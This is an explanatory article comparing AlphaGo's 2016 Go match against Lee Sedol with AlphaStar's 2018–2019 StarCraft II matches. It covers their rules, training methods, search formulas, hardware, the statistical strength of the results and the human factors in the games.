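# AlphaGo against Lee Sedol and AlphaStar at StarCraft II: two milestones compared

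## The two matches: games, players, rules and results

AlphaGo and AlphaStar are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game with a professional tournament circuit. In December 2018 it beat two professionals by five games to nil each, and in January 2019 it lost a single live game to one of them. People still cite both contests as AI milestones, often together, although they differ in the kind of game, the conditions of play and how much the human players could learn about their opponent.

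### Go and StarCraft II

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a group is removed once enemy stones fill every empty point next to it. Under the Chinese rules used in Seoul, a player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the empty points they surround. White also gets a fixed compensation, called komi, for moving second. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running report on the match, gave komi as 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw. Both players see the whole position, chance plays no part, and each may think about a move for as long as the clock allows. A player who sees no way to win resigns. Professional ranks run from 1 dan up to 9 dan. The weaker player can place extra handicap stones before play begins, and the number of stones roughly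 measures the gap in strength.

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, has no turns. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, technology and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players must manage their economy and overall plan ("macro") while also controlling single units in battle ("micro"). They see only what lies near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Before the game, each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Most professionals specialise in one race. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement from January of that year, lists the lack of a single best strategy among the game's difficulties. As in rock-paper-scissors, plan A may beat plan B, and B may beat C, while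 C beats A.

Players also have far more options in StarCraft II than in Go, where there are at most 361 points to choose from. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 *Nature* paper on AlphaStar by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, puts the number of choices at a single step of StarCraft II at about 10²⁶. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

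### How the programs learned

Both programs use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure changes gradually until the function produces the outputs its designers want. The final version of AlphaStar had 139 million weights and needed 55 million of them during play.

Both programs began with imitation learning, in which the network learned to predict what a human player did next from positions in recorded games. Imitation alone is limited because it aims at playing like the people in the records, so DeepMind continued with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The programs trained through self-play, against copies or earlier versions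 of themselves. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992, as an early example of combining self-play with a neural network. Unlike AlphaStar, AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves and replies during the game.

### Seoul, March 2016

Before AlphaGo played Lee, DeepMind invited another professional, Fan Hui, to its London office in October 2015 for a match behind closed doors. Fan was a 2-dan and the reigning European champion, and AlphaGo beat him 5–0. In their *Nature* paper describing the program, Silver and colleagues (2016) called this the first time a computer had beaten a human professional at full-sized Go. Earlier programs had beaten 9-dan players only with four or five handicap stones. By then AlphaGo had also won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs,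 according to *AlphaGo*, Google's public announcement of January 2016.

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played two sets of five games that week in London, according to *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the referee Toby Manning's report for the British Go Association. In the morning games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. In the afternoon games, they had only the 30-second periods. AlphaGo won the morning set 5–0, which is the published score, and the afternoon set 3–2.

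Lee was a much stronger opponent than Fan. He had turned professional at 12, held the top rank of 9 dan, and had won 18 international titles by age 33, the second-highest total of any player at the time. Hassabis called him "the top Go player of the past decade", which was a fair description of his career, though Lee may not have been the best player in the world when the match took place. Go has no single official world ranking, but some lists placed him fourth in early 2016.

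The match ran from 9 to 15 March, and all five games were to be played whatever the score. Neither side had a handicap. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods (*byoyomi*). A player in overtime used up a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move. AlphaGo won the match, and DeepMind gave the $1 million winner's prize to charities and Go organisations. Lee received $150,000 for taking part and another $20,000 for the game he won.

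AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five ended in resignation, so there are no official margins, but they seem to have varied considerably. According to the British Go Association's game-by-game report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned game two and only about two and a half behind at the end of game five. Time pressure fell mostly on Lee. He finished the first game with almost half an hour left but went into overtime in the other four. By the end of game three, he had used two overtime periods, while AlphaGo still had 8 minutes and 31 seconds of main time.

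### StarCraft II, December 2018 to autumn 2019

DeepMind held its StarCraft matches in private and announced them afterwards. On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, who plays for the esports organisation Team Liquid. TLO plays Zerg professionally, but he played Protoss in the match because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for Protoss against Protoss. He had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the public ranking system, with Protoss. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat his teammate Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. This was the more serious test, because MaNa specialises in Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

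All ten games used the same map, Catalyst, and the same version of the game. AlphaStar received the game state through the raw interface, which gave it every visible part of the map at once. Critics soon objected to this and to the speed of its play.

DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game and beat a new prototype that had trained for seven days. The prototype used a camera interface, which limited it to about one screen's worth of the map at a time. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa (2019) counts eleven different versions of AlphaStar, one for each of the eleven games.

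A larger test followed that summer on the ladder, StarCraft II's public matchmaking system, which pairs players of similar strength and gives each a Match Making Rating (MMR). Blizzard Entertainment announced the terms on 10 July 2019 in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*. AlphaStar would play one-on-one games in Europe, under anonymous accounts, against players who had opted in to possibly facing it. It would use a camera-like view, have tighter speed limits than in the earlier matches, and not learn from the games. AlphaStar could now play all three races, and its final versions reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings placed them in Grandmaster league, above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

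| Date | Contest | Human side | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2016 | Go, game 1 | Lee Sedol, Black | Two hours each plus overtime, no handicap | AlphaGo won, 186 moves |
| 10 March 2016 | Go, game 2 | Lee Sedol, White | Same | AlphaGo won, 211 moves |
| 12 March 2016 | Go, game 3 | Lee Sedol, Black | Same | AlphaGo won, 176 moves |
| 13 March 2016 | Go, game 4 | Lee Sedol, White | Same | Lee won, 180 moves |
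| 15 March 2016 | Go, game 5 | Lee Sedol, Black | Same | AlphaGo won, 280 moves |
| 12 December 2018 | StarCraft II, five games | TLO, not on his usual race | Private, Protoss only, one map, raw interface | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | StarCraft II, five games | MaNa, on his usual race | Same, after another week of training | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | StarCraft II, one game | MaNa | Live, new prototype with camera interface | MaNa won |
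| From July 2019 | StarCraft II ladder | Players in Europe who opted in | Anonymous, all three races, camera interface, tighter speed limits | Grandmaster rating with each race |

### What the scores alone support

Five games are very few. Suppose that AlphaGo had the same chance *p* of beating Lee in every game, and that no game influenced another. The exact 95 percent confidence interval then consists of the values of *p* under which the actual score would not have been a great surprise, with 2.5 percent as the cut-off on each side. The lower end is the value at which a program would win four or more games out of five only 2.5 percent of the time:

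5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.28.

The upper end is the value at which it would win four or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99.

The 4–1 score is compatible with a true win rate for AlphaGo anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent. On the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, that range runs from some 160 points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger. A program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time. The match did prove that a computer could beat a player of his class repeatedly and without a handicap. But the score alone doesn't show that AlphaGo was clearly the better player in March 2016, and that claim has to rest on the content of the games or on later evidence.

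AlphaStar's ten wins in ten games support a stronger claim. The 95 percent interval for its win rate runs from about 0.69, the solution to *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, to 1. An evenly matched program would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. However, the ten games combine two opponents, one of whom was playing his second-best race. For the five games against MaNa alone, the lower end drops to about 0.48, just below even.

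All of these intervals depend on the assumption of a constant chance and independent games, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Lee arrived in Seoul knowing little about AlphaGo and changed his approach during the match. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan professional, thought that Lee had tried to unsettle AlphaGo with difficult moves in the first game and had played safe in the second. According to the American commentator Michael Redmond, Lee returned to his own style in the third. The British Go Association reported that Lee told reporters he had underestimated the program in game one, missed chances in game two and felt too much pressure in game three. The first eleven moves of game four repeated those of game two, so Lee had already seen AlphaGo play that opening. After Lee won game four, another commentator, Song Taegon, suggested that he could now "read AlphaGo better".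 The rules called for a random choice of colour in the fifth game, but Lee asked to play Black because he thought a win with Black would be worth more, and Hassabis agreed.

If Lee was learning, AlphaGo's chance of winning was falling over the week, and no single *p* describes the match. Lee's fatigue or discouragement could instead have raised AlphaGo's chance. His win in game four and close loss in game five are too little evidence to tell.

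In the StarCraft matches, the program changed from game to game. DeepMind drew its agents, as it calls the individual trained versions, from a large pool and used none twice. Some favoured quite different armies and plans. The ten games therefore measured the average strength of a group, and a player who found a weakness in one agent could not count on the next one sharing it. This probably made adaptation harder for TLO and MaNa than it was for Lee. The agents in the second series had also trained for an extra week. Adding the live game gives ten wins in eleven, with an interval of about 59 to 99.8 percent for the win rate, but the prototype that lost had a different interface and less training, so it is not clear how to interpret that interval.

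Fan Hui's ten games against AlphaGo show how hard it is to tell a real effect from luck in so few games. He lost all five slow games but only three of the five fast ones, although he told Manning that he expected to do better with more time. If the format made no difference, his two wins would still both fall among the fast games about 22 percent of the time.

The ladder test was meant to improve on these points. It included 360 games, counting those played by weaker versions from earlier in training. Vinyals (2019) explains in *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanied the *Nature* paper, that Blizzard and professional players had judged 60 games enough to rate a new professional to within 50 MMR. This is more precise than the Seoul match allowed. In Blizzard's model, the chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated *s* is roughly Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal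 distribution, so a 50-point lead gives only about a 53.5 percent chance of winning.

Under the same model, the final Protoss version of AlphaStar would have had about a 46 percent chance of beating TLO, far lower than the earlier 5–0 result suggests. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 most recent ladder games and got a rating of 6,334, almost exactly his ladder rating. The final Protoss version was rated 6,275. The comparison with the 5–0 result is loose, because the final version played under tighter limits than the one that beat TLO in December, and TLO was playing an unfamiliar race in that match.

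The ladder calculation also assumes independent games, but the assumption is more plausible here. Opponents did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, the matchmaking system chose them, and the program was not learning from the results. Anonymity was still hard to maintain. It broke down after 50 games in the middle stage of the test, and DeepMind stopped that stage while the rating was still rising. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that their conditions do not directly measure how far a player could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. MaNa, whose one win came in his sixth game against the system, praised the final version in October 2019 but added, in a remark DeepMind included in its announcement, that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

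## How AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, so checking every possible continuation would mean examining roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo searches only a tiny fraction of them. A policy network selects promising moves, so the search considers fewer options at each position. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

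DeepMind invented few of AlphaGo's components. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a post based on a lecture at Cornell University, describes the program as a combination of fairly standard methods at a very large scale. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search since the 2000s, and AlphaGo's new idea was to guide the search with trained neural networks.

### Training the networks

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people. The data came from KGS, an online Go server, and consisted of about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players. For each position *s*, the network gives every legal move *a* a probability, *p*(*a*|*s*). Training changed the network's weights, written σ, in whatever direction made the human's actual move more probable:

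Δσ ∝ ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂σ.

Here Δσ is the change in the weights, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On positions that DeepMind had kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time. The best network from any other group had matched it 44.4 percent of the time.

DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy that recognises only small local patterns of stones. It matched the human move 24.2 percent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo used this fast policy for playouts, in which the program plays a position through to the end of the game to see who wins.

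A copy of the policy network then went on to self-play. It played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. With *z* for the result of a game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and ρ for the weights of this copy, the training rule for each move was

Δρ ∝ *z* × ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂ρ.

This is the same rule as for imitation, except that it adds the factor *z* and uses the network's own moves instead of a human's. A win makes every move the network played in that game more likely, and a loss makes every move less likely, including the good ones. The method works because good moves appear more often in wins, and over many games this outweighs the noise. After one day of this training, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although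 Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead.

The value network, *v*(*s*), predicts the result *z* from a position *s*. The team first tried to train it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and took only one position from each. For variety, the imitation network played the early moves, the program inserted one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The errors on training and new positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

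The version described above beat Fan Hui in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on a later version called AlphaGo Zero, lists what DeepMind changed before the Seoul match. The networks were larger and trained for longer. The value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this process several times, using each stronger version to generate training games for the next. In DeepMind's internal tournaments, the October version had an Elo rating of 3,144 and the Seoul version 3,739. With a 595-point advantage, the newer version should win about 97 percent of games against the older one, though the gap may be smaller against human opponents.

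### Choosing a move

During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play forward from the current position. For every move *a* in a position *s* that the search has already explored, the program keeps three numbers:

- *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the policy network gave the move
- *N*(*s*, *a*), the number of simulations that have tried it
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average result of those simulations, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win

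At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*). The term *u* is a bonus that steers the search towards promising moves it has not yet tried much:

*u*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*N*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The bonus grows with the probability the policy network assigns to the move and shrinks each time a simulation tries it. On the opponent's turns in a simulation, the same rule picks a move from the opponent's point of view.

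Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61, or about 0.33, so its total is 0.43. Move B has a probability of 0.05, nine visits and the same average result. Its bonus is 0.25 and its total is 0.35, so the next simulation follows A. If B's average result were 0.20, its total would be 0.45 and the simulation would follow B. After 10,000 simulations in the same proportions, both bonuses have fallen to about 0.03, and the choice between the moves depends almost entirely on their average results. However, a move with a tiny probability may get such a small bonus that the search hardly examines it. DeepMind later connected this weakness with the loss in game four.

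Eventually the simulation arrives at a position *s′* at the edge of what the search has explored. AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives its estimate *v*(*s′*), and the fast policy plays the game out to the end, with result *z*. The program then mixes the two:

*V*(*s′*) = (1 − λ) *v*(*s′*) + λ*z*.

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the playout. DeepMind used 0.5, so both count equally. For every move on the line of play that led to *s′*, the program raises *N* by one and recalculates *Q* as the average of *V* over all simulations that have gone through that move. Once about 40 simulations have reached a position at the edge, the program adds it to the tree and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves that follow.

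At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is usually also the move with the highest *Q*, but visit counts are less sensitive to luck, which can give a high average to a move tried only a few times. If the most-visited move doesn't have the highest *Q*, AlphaGo searches for longer. It also keeps searching during the opponent's turn.

The probabilities *P*, used to select candidate moves, come from the network trained to imitate human games. The self-play network was the stronger player, but Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the imitation network. They suggest that this is because humans choose among a varied set of good moves, while self-play had concentrated on a single best one. The value network, which provided most of the evaluation of the resulting positions, gave better results when trained on games by the self-play network.

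The team also measured what each part contributed by removing it. These ratings are for the October version on a single machine, with five seconds per move:

| Version of the program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| With simple pattern rules in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

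Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in the same tournament, had a rating of 1,929. Removing AlphaGo's search lowered its rating by nearly 1,400 points, far more than removing any single source of information. The crude playouts contributed more than the value network. That may have changed by the Seoul match, because DeepMind had retrained the value network.

### Maximising the chance of winning

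The result *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the score. If a move leads to a win with probability *p*, its *Q* should therefore approach *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. One of AlphaGo's creators said at the time of the match that AlphaGo would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20. Those chances correspond to *Q* = 0.98 and *Q* = 0.60. A program that maximised its average score would choose the 80 percent chance unless its losses in the other 20 percent of games were enormous, because the wins alone would add 16 points to its average.

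In an even position, it hardly matters whether a program maximizes its points or its chance of winning, because the same moves usually do both. The difference matters late in a game that AlphaGo is winning. If ten moves all win 99 percent of the time, nothing in the program favours the one that wins by the most points. AlphaGo can even rate a move that gives up three points but removes a complication above one that keeps both. Human players tend to keep their points in such positions to protect against their own later mistakes, so AlphaGo's choices looked careless to them.

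Move 167 in game two is the best-known example of an AlphaGo move that looked slack. Commentators took it for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, but he was still well behind when he resigned 44 moves later. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, suggested that such moves might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate had strongly favoured a win since the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

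This explanation applies only to moves that lose points while the chance of winning stays high. AlphaGo also played moves that lowered its chance of winning, most obviously in game four.

### The advantage on the board

AlphaGo was better than Lee at judging positions across the whole board, reading ahead, and playing as steadily late in a game as early on. These strengths were clearer in some games than in others.

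In game one, Lee tried to test the program with an unusual seventh move. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru thought the move was a mistake and AlphaGo's reply was accurate and efficient. Lee began to recover at move 81. He then spent more than ten minutes thinking about AlphaGo's move 102, on the right side of the board, and Ormerod judged that Lee's move 129 lost him the game. Afterwards Lee told reporters that he had not known AlphaGo would play "in such a perfect manner" (*In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*, The Christian Science Monitor). The professional Cho Hanseung thought the program had improved greatly since October.

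After Lee's first two defeats, some players still doubted whether AlphaGo was strong in the way a top professional is, and neither game had included a serious ko fight. A ko is a position in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to recapture must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Ko fights are hard to calculate because the local result depends on the rest of the board.

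Game three removed many professionals' doubts about AlphaGo's strength. Lee played black and opened by staking out a large area, which AlphaGo invaded at move 12. The invasion left AlphaGo with a weak group, which it successfully defended against one of the best attacking players in the world. An thought Lee might already have lost the game with move 31, and Andy Jackson of the American Go Association considered it over by move 35. Lee attacked again at moves 77, 115 and 125 without success, and from move 131 he set up a complicated ko. In the middle of that fight, AlphaGo played move 148 in a different part of the board. An and Ormerod singled out this move because a player can safely leave such a fight only with a secure lead. Lee resigned at move 176.

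An and Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was "simply stronger than any known human Go player". Redmond, quoted in Hassabis's report, said that it had been "ready for everything, including the fights". Tanguy Chouard, a *Nature* editor who followed the match in Seoul, wrote that for him the drama of man against machine had faded. The third game was persuasive because Lee had been able to choose how to fight. He attacked early and in his own style, then started the kind of ko fight that had been missing from the first two games, and AlphaGo handled both. AlphaGo lost the fourth game the next day.

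Game five is a better guide to the limits of AlphaGo's reading. Between moves 48 and 58, it let Lee capture a group of stones in the lower right. Hassabis called this a "bad mistake". Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had overlooked the "tombstone squeeze", a long capturing sequence that human players learn as a pattern but a program has to work out from scratch. Fan had access to AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning. In *Challenge Match*, the commentary on the game that DeepMind published, he reports that they had barely moved. He agrees that a human looking for the best local move would call the choice foolish. But AlphaGo's next move, at 60, worked only because of the dead stones, and by move 68 its estimate was above 70 percent.

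Fan also praises an earlier move in the same game, White 40, as an example of whole-board thinking. This single jump loosely linked White's scattered groups, limited Black's prospects at the top and began to enclose the centre. He reports that nobody had expected it but everyone agreed with it once they saw it. If his account is right, AlphaGo judged the whole board well enough to win game five despite a local reading error. However, the estimates are AlphaGo's own, and it had been badly wrong in the previous game. Redmond found it hard to say at any stage who was ahead.

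It is difficult to tell from the games whether judgement or calculation mattered more. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a game AlphaGo played against itself, describes the program's calculation as "perhaps its greatest strength", because it allows severe moves that look like overreaching. AlphaGo's ratings with individual parts removed suggest that the two contributions can't be cleanly separated, since the search depends on the networks for both its candidate moves and its evaluations.

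### How much the hardware mattered

Reports differ on the hardware AlphaGo used in Seoul. Some give 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs, which run neural networks much faster). Others give 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Both pairs of numbers appear in the 2016 *Nature* paper by Silver and colleagues, but the numbers there describe the October 2015 version. AlphaGo played Fan Hui on the smaller machine, and the larger one was the biggest DeepMind tested.

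In May 2016 Google announced that it had built its own chip for machine learning, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that AlphaGo had used these chips against Lee. Silver and colleagues (2017) reported that it used 48 TPUs in place of GPUs, so neither GPU figure describes the Seoul machine. The CPU figures are harder to rule out, because the program still needed CPUs for its playouts.

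Google's staff gave the chips a good deal of credit while presenting them as a new product. Jouppi wrote that they enabled AlphaGo to "think" much faster and look farther ahead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the TPU AlphaGo's "secret sauce", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016).

DeepMind's measurements suggest that adding hardware helped AlphaGo a lot at first and much less later. On a single machine with two seconds per move, going from one GPU to two raised the October version from 2,181 to 2,738 Elo, while going from four to eight added only 40 points. The system that played Fan Hui had 176 GPUs and was rated 250 points higher than the eight-GPU machine. Expanding it to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs added another 28 points, which corresponds to about a 54 percent chance of beating the smaller version.

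After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero later played 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee, with the same two hours per side as in Seoul. It won every game, running on four TPUs against its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues also found that replacing the Seoul version's network design with AlphaGo Zero's added roughly 1,200 Elo points when the search, training data and thinking time stayed the same. Better networks could therefore more than make up for having one-twelfth of the hardware.

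Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so it did not win by examining more positions than anyone else could. Computing power still mattered, because training AlphaGo Zero took millions of games of self-play on many machines. Nobody tested whether the version that played in Seoul would have beaten Lee on four TPUs.

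### Unfamiliarity and pressure

Lee could prepare only from AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, which were five months old. Professionals who studied them gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game against Lee, according to a University of Toronto article about a member of the DeepMind team. Even at 10 percent per game, a program would win at least four of five games less than once in 2,000 matches. The professionals may have judged the October games quite well, but by March the program was nearly 600 Elo points stronger, and Lee had no way to know that.

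Lee was at a disadvantage because he had no recent AlphaGo games to study, and this probably hurt him in game one, when he used an early move to test the program. DeepMind had not prepared AlphaGo for Lee's style either. It trained the program on games by players on an online server and on games the program played against itself.

If unfamiliarity had been the main cause of the result, Lee should have done better as the match went on. Games four and five fit that pattern. Game three does not, because Lee had already played the program twice and then suffered what many thought was his clearest defeat. The veteran player Kwon Kap-yong saw the opposite trend, saying in the South China Morning Post's *Game over! Google AI computer wipes floor with South Korean Go champion* that "the machine was increasingly gaining the upper hand", but his view is hard to reconcile with the last two games. Unfamiliarity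 may explain part of the 4–1 margin, but it does not explain well why Lee lost the match.

After game five, Lee told reporters that he did not think AlphaGo was more skilled than he was, but he thought no human could match it in concentration and psychological factors.

There is some evidence that psychological pressure may have contributed to Lee's defeat. AlphaGo does not get tired or discouraged, and it runs the same search whether it is ahead or behind. Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's loss in game two on mistakes Lee made in overtime. In game five, Fan Hui noticed Lee's hands shaking badly around move 29. Fan also thinks AlphaGo's "unfeeling rhythm" unnerves opponents and may be the hardest thing about playing it. Lee's only win came after he had lost the match, when he perhaps had less to fear.

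Time pressure alone cannot explain Lee's losses. AlphaGo also went into overtime in games two and five, and in game one it used nearly all of its two hours while Lee had time to spare. Game three turned against Lee within the first 50 moves. In game five, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had reached 84 percent by move 90, when Lee still had 46 minutes left. He didn't go into overtime until move 150.

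Nerves are harder to rule out than lack of time, but game five allows a rough check. At move 79, Lee retreated to make his group safe when he could have pushed out into the centre. Fan believes Lee would have pushed out in nine games out of ten, and attributes the retreat mainly to overconfidence after his gains in the corner. If any move in the match was a psychological lapse, this was probably it. But AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was already above 70 percent eleven moves before the retreat and was 76 percent after it, so by that estimate Lee was well behind before he made the mistake.

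## How AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals

AlphaStar issued several commands a second and did not look ahead during a game, whereas AlphaGo could spend minutes looking ahead before it played a move. A single neural network took in what was visible and output AlphaStar's next command, so any ability to plan had to be in the network's weights before the game started.

David Choi, a DeepMind researcher who helped build AlphaStar, explains in a 2020 master's thesis that tree search is hard to apply to StarCraft because there are too many possible actions, much of the position is hidden, and the game never pauses for planning. A Go program knows the exact position that follows any move, but a StarCraft program would have to guess what the opponent has before it could simulate a reply. David Silver, who worked on both AlphaGo and AlphaStar, said in a public question session after the January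 2019 broadcast that some poker programs handle hidden information by reasoning explicitly about the cards the opponent may hold. AlphaStar instead learned behaviour that tended to beat its opponents, without building a model of what they could see.

### Imitation, then a league

The December 2018 network had about 70 million weights, roughly half as many as the final 2019 version. Part of it served as a memory, which a StarCraft player needs because things go out of view. For example, if a scout spots an enemy worker heading for an empty corner of the map, there may be a new base there a few minutes later.

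For the imitation stage, DeepMind trained the network on anonymised recordings of human games that Blizzard had released. The network predicted each of a player's actions from everything the player had seen and done up to that point. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said in an April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the players were rated about 3,500 or higher. He said the team also gave the network each player's rating during training, so they could later have it play in the style of a particular rating. When set to 6,000, it issued more commands and ran a better economy than when set to 3,000, but its results were much worse than a real 6,000-rated player's. DeepMind reported that this first agent won 95 percent of its games against the "Elite" computer opponent that comes with StarCraft II. That opponent plays at about the level of gold league, the third lowest of seven.

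For the self-play that followed, the simplest method would have been for each agent to play against its own latest version. Silver said that agents trained by naive self-play tended to get stuck on particular strategies or forget how to beat earlier ones. This is a risk in any game that resembles rock-paper-scissors. If an agent mostly plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock, so each agent beats the one before it without being better overall.

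DeepMind's solution was to train its agents in a league. The training system regularly froze copies of the agents and kept them as permanent opponents, while new agents branched off from existing ones. The more games an old opponent still won against a current agent, the more often that agent faced it, so an agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy soon had to relearn it.

The agents also had different goals. One might aim to beat a single rival, and another to beat a range of opponents while building more of one kind of unit. Most received a reward only for the result. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that received 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor, a unit that launches an exploding ball of energy. Such an agent can be useful without being the strongest in the league, because it gives the others practice against Disruptors. Vinyals said in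 the podcast that ordinary self-play found only some of the risky openings, early attacks and raids that human players use, and that the league was meant to cover them all.

DeepMind kept using human games after the imitation stage. Throughout training, it penalised agents for departing too far from human behaviour, because some strategies are almost impossible to find by experiment. Choi's example is an attack with Banshees, Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to check the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research cloaking and use it at the right moments. If any step is missing, the plan is worse than not trying it, so an agent that discovers one step at a time is not rewarded along the way.

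The favoured strategies changed a good deal as the league went on. Early agents liked quick, risky attacks, such as building gun turrets next to the enemy base. Later ones learned to defend against these and put more into their economies. The league ran for 14 days, with 16 of Google's TPU chips for each agent, and the most experienced agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft. At ten minutes a game, that is

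200 × 365 × 24 × 6 ≈ 10.5 million games.

Once trained, an agent could run on a single desktop graphics processor. Before the first match, Vinyals told the team in an email that he expected AlphaStar to lose 5–0 to TLO.

### A new opponent every game

DeepMind chose agents from the league's Nash distribution, which is the mixture of agents that an opponent can exploit least. In rock-paper-scissors, this mixture is one third of each. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, any reply to it has the same expected result:

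⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0.

This protection works only if the opponent doesn't know which strategy they will face. A player who has faced rock and knows it will be played again can play paper. DeepMind never used the same agent twice, so TLO and MaNa could not counter a strategy they knew would return.

Silver suggested thinking of the league as one player with a mixture of strategies. On that view, changing agents between games is like a professional changing plans. But professionals keep many of their habits when they change plans, and an opponent has time to find those habits over a five-game match. Shamus Young, a game developer and critic, argued in The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* (2019) that the human players often noticed a weakness but could not exploit it before the game ended. They felt afterwards that they could have beaten the same agent in a second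 game.

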